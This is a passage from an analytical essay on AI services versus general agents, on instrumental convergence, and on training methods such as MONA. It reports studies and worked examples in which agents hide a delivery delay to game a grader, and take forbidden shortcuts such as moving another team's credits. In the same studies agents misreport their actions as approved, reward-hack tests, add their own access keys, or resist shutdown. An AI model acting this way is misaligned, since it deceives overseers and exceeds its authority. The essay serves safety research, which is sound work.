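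Drexler accepts that machines should make "tactical" decisions, such as how to steer a car or when to launch a defensive missile. But he expects people to keep the strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed. They could choose from a short list of good options, or approve a plan in advance that lets machines respond quickly. This approach seems right for choosing a firm's main supplier for the next five years. It is less helpful for the many decisions that fall between tactical and strategic, such as whether to accept bearings that will arrive two days late. Waiting an hour for approval does little harm once, but a job may contain dozens of such decisions.

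**Learning.** An agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a supplier gives a discount on orders above a certain size, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 bearings. A buyer can find the exact threshold with ten quotes by asking each time about the middle of the remaining range. A system that only studies past orders of random sizes might need a thousand or more to get as close. Gwern also points out that a robot arm moving at random would almost never grip anything, so a system would learn very little about gripping from recordings of those movements. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly describe every action as partly an experiment, because its outcome may contradict what the agent expected.

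The services model separates this kind of learning from everyday work. Drexler's example is Tesla, which trains software centrally on driving experience from its whole fleet. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and engineers can test the new software before any car uses it. AlphaGo, the program that became superhuman at Go partly by playing against itself, also fits the model. It explored during training, but the finished program only has to choose moves in a game. Pooling helps much less with the company-specific skills that Dwarkesh Patel had in mind, because nobody else has relevant experience to pool.

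**Choice of computation.** Gwern also counts choices inside a program as actions. A network often gets better results when it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and when to look something up in an external memory. Advocates of bounded services can accept nearly all of this. A translation system that spends longer on a difficult sentence is still only translating, and Drexler cites some of the same techniques as ways to build services. But if a system can also decide to search the web, write a program or buy data, it is choosing subgoals in the outside world. The more freely it can do that, the more it resembles a general agent.

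### When is one general system cheaper?

Drexler's case also depends on costs. A business has economies of scope when producing several things together costs less than producing them separately:

$$C(a,b) < C(a) + C(b)$$

A pump factory may be able to make valves cheaply because it already owns the lathes. In 2019, Drexler saw no compelling advantage in training a single system for tasks as different as conversation and driving. It was difficult to transfer what a system had learned even between similar games.

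*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, argues that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. In its deliberately extreme example, automating each task separately costs \$1 trillion, but developers could instead build a general model for \$999 billion and adapt it to each task for \$1 billion. With the general model, automating two tasks would cost about \$1 trillion instead of \$2 trillion, and each further task would cost \$1 billion instead of \$1 trillion.

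More generally, let $F$ be the cost of the general model, $a$ the cost of adapting it to a task, and $s$ the cost of a separate system for that task. The general model is cheaper overall if the number of tasks $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{s-a}$$

If separate systems cost only \$10 billion each, the general model in the example would become cheaper at the 112th task. So the more kinds of work developers want to automate, the stronger the case for a general model.

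The post adds that specialised models would stay in use because they are cheaper to run. Suppose a small model for one task costs \$100,000 to make and saves a cent per use. It pays for itself after ten million uses. Routine purchase orders could easily reach that number, but requests for unusual metal sleeves probably never will. Specialised models would therefore take over the common tasks, while the general model would still handle the rare ones.

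In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler is more optimistic about specialists. The computing needed to train a model rises roughly with the square of its size, so the computing for one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. The 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters in total, but much of that capacity would duplicate the same knowledge, such as English grammar. Training them would also require data for 10,000 specialities, and Drexler acknowledges that the necessary experts mostly work in places like hospitals and universities, not AI companies.

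Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that firms stop growing partly because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and that AGI could reduce this cost. Lower coordination costs would make it easier to run one very large organisation, but they could also make it easier for many separate services to work together.

### General models, specialised settings

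A few general models became the common base for a huge range of products, while much of the specialisation moved into the tools, instructions and permissions around them. The same model can review a contract for one customer and fix a program for another. *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives the example of Biomni, a biomedical research system in which one language model uses 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

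Drexler admits in the same essay that he had no idea language models would become so general. He thinks the broader picture still holds because large models increasingly coordinate specialists, so "generality itself becomes a specialty". In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits him with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as one independent agent.

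In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models, whose copies shared the same memories and largely the same values. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service, and that human assistants can be very general even though the economy divides their labour.

The two sides disagreed partly because one was discussing the services customers buy and the other was discussing the models developers train. A customer who buys an accounting assistant and a coding assistant has bought two services, even if the same model runs both. In that case, the developer had to train one model to do both jobs, so the narrowness of each service does not show that narrow training would have been enough.

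### What falls between the services?

The main objection to the services model is that something must divide up the job and handle whatever no service covers. Suppose the pump firm has separate services for checking stock, comparing prices, placing orders, drawing parts and planning production. When the bearing supplier goes out of business, the ordering service reports that the order has failed, and the price service finds no other bearing of the right size. Both services have worked correctly. The drawing service could design a sleeve to make a narrower bearing fit, but nobody has requested that design.

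Drexler answers that coordination can be a service too. He suggests representing tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, with similar ones close together, so that the system can send each request to the nearest suitable service. If there isn't one, the request goes to a service that develops new services. In principle this can handle requests nobody has made before. But the firm's original request, "find a bearing of this size", would keep going to the price service. The hard part is thinking of the request "design a sleeve", which the system would then send to the right place.

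Drexler also says that comprehensive services would, by definition, include anything a general agent could do, because they include coordinating other services. This is consistent, but Drexler thereby concedes much of the objection. A service that accepts the goal "keep the production line supplied" and decides what to request, and from whom, may need to generate open-ended subgoals. It would still be one entry on the list of services, like the single very broad method that turned a task library into a planner.

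Setting bounds on the service does not change this. The firm could give the coordinator \$5,000 and a deadline of the 14th, and it could still think of a sleeve, or of borrowing bearings from a competitor. Limits on time and money restrict how much it can do more than what kinds of subgoal it can think of. (What those limits do for safety is a separate matter.)

Not every coordinator needs this ability. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action, so it has to form its own subgoals. But most of these are familiar, such as changing lanes or going round a parked van. A purchasing coordinator could also manage with familiar subgoals most of the time, but the difficulty is what it does when none of them fits.

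### What it costs to ask a person

A fixed workflow could send every failed order to a clerk, who would think of the sleeve and ask the drawing service to draw it. The firm's machines would then not need to generate open-ended subgoals. Whether the firm could afford this depends on how often orders fail.

Suppose the firm places 1,000 orders a month. A routine order takes a clerk 15 minutes and an exception takes 40. Services handle all the routine orders, and the clerk handles all the exceptions. The last column shows how much more time the firm would save with a general coordinator that could resolve four in five exceptions by itself.

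| Exceptions | Clerk's hours before automation | Clerk's hours with services | Further hours saved by a general coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 271 | 33 | 27 |
| 20% | 333 | 133 | 107 |
| 50% | 458 | 333 | 267 |

If 5% of orders are exceptions, bounded services save 88% of the clerk's time, and the firm may not care much about the rest. If half are exceptions, the services save only 27%, and most of the remaining savings require a coordinator that can handle unfamiliar problems. Purchasing may be near the top of the table, while investigating fraud or running a building site is probably closer to the bottom.

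Drexler observes that if thousands of copies of a service learn from the same pool of experience, a person may have to explain each new situation only once. When a clerk at one firm solves the problem of the narrow bearing, the solution can become a workflow for every other firm with the same problem.

The table also assumes that the services can detect exceptions. One reader in the *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* discussion proposed training a separate network to compress and reconstruct the kinds of input that the main system was trained on. If the network reconstructed a new input badly, the input was probably unfamiliar, and control would pass to a simpler, more trustworthy system. This might catch an email in an unexpected language, but it would probably miss an ordinary-looking confirmation from a supplier who was about to ship the wrong alloy.

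Relying on a clerk can also cause delays. If the bankruptcy notice arrives on Friday evening and the clerk reads it on Monday morning, the firm has lost more than two days of the three weeks it had. If its competitors use a coordinator that starts work immediately, the firm might mind the delay more than the clerk's wages.

### How much can people check?

Even a coordinator that never needed help would produce work that somebody might have to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this, and not what machines can do, will increasingly limit how much people can delegate. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. They sort work into four zones:

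| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A purchase order belongs in the safe industrial zone because a clerk can compare it with the request in a minute. A year of automated negotiations with suppliers might belong in the runaway risk zone, because nobody could easily tell whether the agent had got good terms or ruined the firm's reputation. Catalini and colleagues think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people could check the results in seconds.

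The time people need to check agents' work can limit how much they gain by delegating. Suppose a job takes a person three hours to do and 15 minutes to check. In a six-hour day, that person could do two jobs or check 24, so delegation can increase their output at most twelvefold, however many agents are available. To get 240 jobs a day with one checker, a firm would have to leave 216 unchecked. If 5% of the results were faulty, about 11 bad ones would get through every day. Automatic tests can loosen the limit, especially in programming and mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking.

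On balance, this argument favours bounded services, because a well-defined result is easier to check than a year of independent activity. It does not favour dividing work as finely as possible, because each handover also needs checking. If a job passes through 20 services and a person spends three minutes checking each handover, the checks take an hour. A general agent that did the whole job might leave only one result to inspect. A bounded assignment can still include open-ended subgoals, since an engineer can measure whether the sleeve fits without knowing how anyone came up with it.

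Competition has the opposite effect. Catalini and colleagues warn that a firm can profit from deploying agents whose work it can't verify while others bear part of the risk. Automation may also leave fewer people able to check the work, because junior staff learn to judge work partly by doing the routine tasks that machines take over. A clerk who has never placed an ordinary order, for example, may be slow to spot a problem in an unusual one.

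Firms could use AI to check AI's work, and Drexler relied heavily on diverse, independent systems reviewing one another. But if most services are built on a few base models, they may share blind spots. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, whereas two that make identical mistakes will still miss 10%. To get closer to 1%, a firm would have to use checkers that different developers trained on different data, or keep paying people to check the work.

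## How much instrumental reasoning must be trained in?

A firm can give an AI purchasing agent a narrow assignment and a fixed budget and still need it to think of its own steps. How risky that is depends partly on what the steps are for. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. It is bounded if some finite result satisfies it completely, and unbounded if more is always better. The source of an agent's subgoals and the extent of its final goal can vary separately:

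| | Bounded final goal | Unbounded final goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Subgoals from a fixed set** | Order 400 bearings by the usual procedure | Switch to the cheapest listed supplier every night, for as long as the firm exists |
| **Open-ended subgoals** | Get a bearing that fits this pump by the 14th, for at most \$5,000 | Make the firm's purchasing costs as low as possible from now on, by any means |

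Open-ended subgoals do not imply an unbounded final goal. The clerk who thought of the metal sleeve came up with a new subgoal, but the final goal was bounded, because nothing was left to do once the pump had a bearing that fitted. The program that switches suppliers every night is the opposite case, because its job never ends but it never does anything new.

These are only assignments, though, and training may not produce an agent that pursues exactly what its developers intended. If they score thousands of purchasing exercises on cost, the model might learn to cut costs even where nobody asked it to.

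### Why different goals can lead to the same subgoals

Many goals are easier to reach with more money, information or time. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding interruption. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so a sufficiently powerful robot would try to stop anyone from doing that. It would also break into other machines to copy itself. Omohundro assumed a system that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, and thought the argument applied whether or not the system was a neural network.

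*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined in 2012 in the best-known statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish this stronger claim.

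*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis mathematically. It assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the values it places on possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If we know nothing about which outcomes the agent values, we should expect it to favour power, in several senses that Tarsney defines. But we often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants, as when a purchasing agent must choose between a larger budget and an introduction to a new supplier. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which no purchasing agent has.

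In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that rationality then biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

For the thesis to apply to an AI system at work, at least four conditions have to hold:

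- The system chooses actions because of what they lead to.
- It can think of the convergent subgoal, such as avoiding interruption.
- That subgoal helps with the final goal by more than it costs.
- No rule or competing goal outweighs the benefit.

### Where the conditions hold

An agent that orders bearings by the usual procedure may never choose an action for its consequences, and its procedure has no step for avoiding interruption. Turning off the program that switches suppliers every night would forfeit a lot of future savings, but the program can't generate the subgoal of preventing that. A fixed set of subgoals is only as safe as the subgoals in it. For example, if the designers included "ask for a bigger budget", the program might ask for one every night.

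An agent with open-ended subgoals can think of many more options, so it has to weigh their costs and benefits. Suppose that getting the bearings on time is worth \$10,000 and that each supplier independently fails to deliver 5% of the time. A backup order, which the firm can cancel for \$300, cuts the chance of getting no bearings from 5% to 0.25%, so it is worth \$475. A second backup would add only about \$24, so the agent orders one backup and stops. If backups were free, another one would always help a little, so the agent would have no reason to stop. A bounded goal therefore limits an agent's pursuit of resources only if the resources cost something or a rule restricts how many it can acquire.

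The difference between bounded and unbounded goals is clearer when the agent might be replaced. Suppose the firm has a 1% chance of replacing the agent each week. If the agent's job ends in two weeks, it has a 98% chance of finishing, and halving the weekly risk would raise that to 99%. If its job is to cut costs for as long as it can, it can expect about 100 weeks of work, and halving the risk would add another 100. So the agent with the unbounded goal has a much stronger reason to make itself hard to replace. It might still accept replacement if it also had a strong enough rule against interfering with the firm's decisions.

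### How an agent might come to hide a delay

An agent can also arrive at a harmful subgoal that has little to do with power. Suppose that developers train the purchasing agent in a simulated firm. The firm's software flags an order as late if the recorded delivery date is after the day assembly needs the parts. Every Friday, the grader awards 100 points if there are no flags, and subtracts one point for every \$10 the agent has spent. On a Wednesday, a supplier emails to say that bearings due the next Monday will come on Thursday instead. The agent has several options:

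| Action | Chance of no flag | Cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for air freight | 95% | \$400 | 55 |
| Buy a substitute elsewhere | 70% | \$100 | 60 |
| Record the new date and warn assembly | 0% | \$0 | 0 |
| Leave the old date in the record | 90% | \$0 | 90 |

A planner can find the last option by working backwards from its target, as the first-principles planner did to find the sleeve. An order isn't flagged if its recorded date is early enough, and that date stays early enough if nobody changes it. So hiding the delay becomes a useful subgoal, even though nobody trained the agent to deceive and its final goal for the week is bounded.

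Punishing concealment may not help much if the firm rarely checks. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than 300 points for buying a substitute to score better than concealment. A better measure could solve the problem without a penalty. For example, if the grader counted the hours assembly lost, warning assembly early might score best, because the factory could build other pumps first.

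A system without instrumental reasoning could also learn to hide delays. In some training attempts it would happen to leave the old date unchanged, those attempts would score well, and RL would strengthen the habit. So a finite set of procedures does not protect a firm from a bad measure. But the habit would stop working if the firm changed its software to copy dates directly from suppliers' emails. A planner, however, could look for another way to avoid the flag, such as asking the supplier to confirm the old date.

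### Are useful and harmful planning the same ability?

If the same search finds both the sleeve and the concealment, developers may be unable to remove one without the other. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) gives a general argument for this. General intelligence is possible because tasks share subtasks, and getting resources is one of the most common. If every task required its own method, no method could be generally useful. An AI that can earn money by itself is more useful than one that can't. On this view, people want AI to pursue convergent subgoals, and the difficulty is directing that pursuit towards what they want without harmful side effects.

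The post also predicts that "consequentialism", meaning roughly instrumental reasoning rather than the ethical theory, will be pervasive in general intelligences. Its reasons resemble johnswentworth's argument for general-purpose search and are subject to the same uncertainty about what training favours.

Erik Jenner replied to tailcalled that the need for some power doesn't justify seeking any amount of it. A system that builds nanotechnology needs laboratories and computing. Killing everyone who might interfere would make it more likely to succeed, but people don't want it to improve its chances that way. Similarly, the purchasing agent may need \$5,000 but not control of the finance department. tailcalled answered that limiting power may be the wrong aim, because a system could build up a lot of resources and still be safe if it never used them against the people it is supposed to obey.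 The two positions are compatible, but a firm can check an agent's budget much more easily than what the agent would do with unlimited money.

The opposing view is that planning skill can stay specialised. Logan Zoellner, another reader, pointed out that playing Go and factoring large numbers have no subgoals in common, yet one general method might learn both. tailcalled replied that people use quite different algorithms for the two, and that both benefit from more computing power. Game programs seem to be good evidence for specialisation. A chess program can plan far better than any person, but its programmers could specify every legal action, so its plans consist only of chess moves and can't include distracting its opponent. Office work has no complete list of actions, and some of the most useful actions involve influencing other people.

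A more modest hope is that AI systems will be relatively bad at gaining power even when they are very good at other work. People evolved under constant pressure to compete with each other, but under almost none to do engineering. A system trained heavily on engineering and little on competition could be an excellent engineer but bad at scheming. The size of this gap probably depends on the job. A program could conceivably make a fortune trading shares while being good at little else, but to build up a manufacturer in a crowded industry, it would have to outwit competitors, which is much closer to outwitting its owners. Nobody knows how difficult a task has to be before the danger starts, and it is hard to defend any particular threshold over one half as high or ten times as high.

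Even fairly ordinary work like purchasing involves haggling with suppliers and persuading engineers. A language model trained on millions of accounts of office life has also learned that people sometimes hide delays, so specialisation probably can't prevent it from generating the idea of hiding one. It may still be possible to train a model that rarely acts on such ideas.

### Does reinforcement learning make models pursue instrumental goals?

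He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval to test whether RL makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios fall into six groups, which include evading shutdown, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing to share people's aims. In one scenario, which is close to the purchasing example, a model manages a five-day project and a team member falls ill on the first day. The model has to report on progress to a boss who will be angry about the delay and might replace the model.

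Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave this test to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers had released versions from many points in its training. GPT-4o read each response and scored it for instrumental behaviour. The share of responses that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 was as follows:

| Point in training | Instrumental responses |
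|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

RL at first seemed to make the model more inclined to seek power or deceive, and then much less. In a larger 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% before RL to 22.4% at the end.

The decline is more reliable than the peak, because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's responses but only 55% of those at step 200. However, the test limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If RL taught the model to reason for longer, this limit may have cut off some of its later responses before they reached a plan.

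Even if the decline is real, it may depend on what the RL rewarded. This model trained on problems with checkable answers, and as Alparslan and colleagues point out, deception and extra resources do little to help solve a mathematics problem. Money, time and other people's cooperation would be much more useful in a simulated purchasing department. The result is good evidence that RL does not always make models seek power, but weak evidence about the effect of RL on long office jobs.

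### What agents do when a shortcut would help

Models can also talk about a plan without carrying it out, so newer tests let them act. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven leading models ten jobs in a row on a simulated Linux computer and checked for actions that gave a model more power than the job required. For example, a model that had to restrict how people log in might also add its own key, which would let it back in later. In some runs, the instructions warned that the firm would terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its checks.

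Across 2,800 tasks, Azarm and colleagues estimated each model's rate of power-seeking at between 0 and about 5%, after correcting for AI judges that tended to flag too much. The models more often exploited the wording of a task or resisted changes to their goals. The judges caught every case in a separate run where the models were instructed to seek power, so they were probably not overlooking obvious cases.

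In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko studied what makes agents take forbidden shortcuts. Their seven tasks resemble ordinary computer work. In one, a department is about to exceed its cloud computing budget. The agent can reduce the department's usage or request an extension. It also has a tool that can move credits from another team, but the rules forbid this without the finance department's approval. Ten models did each task three times under each of eight conditions, and they took shortcuts in 86 of the 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

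| Condition | Attempts with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 1.9% |
| The same, with a warning that success is critical | 1.9% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden but useful, with the proper route blocked | 17.6% |

The agents were much more likely to take a shortcut when it helped, as we would expect if they chose it for its results. In most cases where an agent took a shortcut, it had tried the proper route first. When the proper route was blocked in the cloud-budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

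Some agents also misreported what they had done. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no coherent planning against users' interests. The tasks had bounded goals, and nearly all the shortcuts were aimed at completing the assigned task.

The differences between models are evidence about whether useful planning can be separated from harmful planning. When the proper route was open, the agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, so nearly all were competent at the work. But Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in about 17% of their attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Both groups could presumably have thought of the shortcut. So models with similar skill at a job can differ greatly in how they use it, at least on short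 tasks like these. This is much less certain for jobs that last for months and have shortcuts that are harder to recognise as forbidden.

### Rewarding steps that a person approves of

Developers could try to keep the planning and change what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which trains an agent to take steps that an overseer expects to turn out well, without rewarding it for how those steps actually turn out.

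In ordinary RL, training favours the action at step $i$ that maximises the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA instead maximises

$$r_i + a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the chances of later success. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what happens next.

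Under ordinary RL, the purchasing agent that leaves the old date in the record on Wednesday gets credit for it on Friday, when the grader finds no flag. With MONA, Friday's score doesn't affect the reward for Wednesday's decision. A reviewer who saw that the agent read the supplier's email and did nothing would rate that low. If the agent recorded the new date and started looking for a substitute, the reviewer would probably approve. The agent can still learn a plan that takes weeks, but only if each step looks sensible to the reviewer.

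In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass, for instance by making the right answer the same in every test. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA, which gave it no reward for writing tests that would make the next step easier, had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

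The setting was deliberately simple, with only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a purchasing agent could write its reviewer a misleading note.

The approval must also come from judging the plan rather than from trying it out. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend. Using nationality would have improved the score. When approval depended on how well a fixed copy of the model decided from the summary, the model learned to hint at nationality by making the tone more or less favourable.

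### What approval costs

An agent trained with MONA can learn only the subgoals that its overseer can recognise as good. This matters most for the subgoals that make open-ended generation valuable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The sleeve is an easier case, because an engineer who would never have thought of it can see that it might work. For much ordinary work, recognising a good step is probably a lot easier than coming up with it, so the loss may be small.

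So far, only small experiments have measured how much performance MONA loses by training agents one step at a time. In the loan task, it did about as well as possible without using nationality, so it lost only gains that the developers did not want. The trade-off was clearer in a simulated grid where an agent had to push a box into a hole. An agent trained one step at a time did the job properly when the approval was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, the agent had to consider more of its future rewards to do well. If it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera that was supposed to end the exercise, so that it could collect the reward twice. With inaccurate approval, an intermediate horizon sometimes gave good results without cheating.

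Reviewing every step would also take a lot of time. In their cost estimate, Erdil and colleagues have a model attempt each exercise 64 times. If each attempt has 50 steps and a person spends a minute on each step, reviewing one exercise takes about 53 hours. Developers would therefore have to train another model to predict people's approval, and the agent might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and suggested more monitoring instead.

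### Limiting time, money and training

Simpler limits can also make harmful subgoals less useful. A deadline removes most of the benefit of resisting replacement, and a spending limit stops an agent from buying endless backups. Permissions can block some actions. If the purchasing agent can't edit delivery dates, it can't falsify them, although it could still fail to forward the supplier's email.

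An agent also needs something acceptable to do when it can't finish the job. In a follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took forbidden shortcuts in 13 of 18 attempts when the proper route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an official way to report the obstacle. The samples are small, but both measures are easy to add. Their main drawback is unfinished work. In the original test, agents completed only 12% of the tasks with blocked routes, and none of those by the proper route, so a firm that enforced every rule would have needed a person to step in to get any of them done.

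Developers could also narrow the mix of training tasks, for example by including plenty of accounting and engineering but leaving out exercises that reward an agent for outmanoeuvring people or gathering resources over a long period. The weak transfer between simulated worlds, at least in small models, gives some reason to think this could limit what an agent is good at. But it would not remove what the model had already learned from text, and an agent good at negotiating with suppliers might still be good at manipulating its manager.

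If a narrow training mixture also left the agent unable to improvise, it might complete very few whole jobs. But most improvisation need not involve skill at gaining influence. An agent might learn to work around broken spreadsheets and missing parts, and pass any hard bargaining to a person. Nobody has measured how much useful work such an agent could do.

### The minimum for each picture of work

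If finite task families cover a job, the system that does it needs almost no instrumental reasoning. It only has to recognise the situation and carry out the right procedure, because the developers can work out which subgoals the procedure needs before the system starts work. The main safety problem is then scoring the training exercises well, so that the system doesn't learn procedures that include hiding delays.

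Work that combines familiar steps in new ways requires somewhat more instrumental reasoning. The system has to know what each step needs and produces, so that it asks engineering for a drawing before it asks the workshop for a sleeve. It can do this with a limited set of actions, and designers can leave out any they don't want it to use. Leaving actions out protects less if the remaining ones are very general, such as "send an email", because the system can use the same action to warn the assembly department or to mislead it.

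If a job requires open-ended subgoals, the system must be able to treat almost anything as a means, including another person's agreement, so its developers can't rely on it being unable to think of a harmful plan. But the job may still need only a bounded final goal, a horizon of a few weeks and a fixed budget. For example, an agent that has to find a bearing by the 14th doesn't need preferences about its own future after that date.

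Work whose results appear only after years is harder to limit in this way. A firm that wants an agent to manage its supplier relationships could give it a new assignment each year and have a person judge whether they are in good shape. This keeps each goal bounded, but the person has to supply the long-term judgement. If the firm wants the agent to supply that judgement, the agent's developers have to train it to make sacrifices now for benefits years later, and an agent trained that way has more to lose from interruption.
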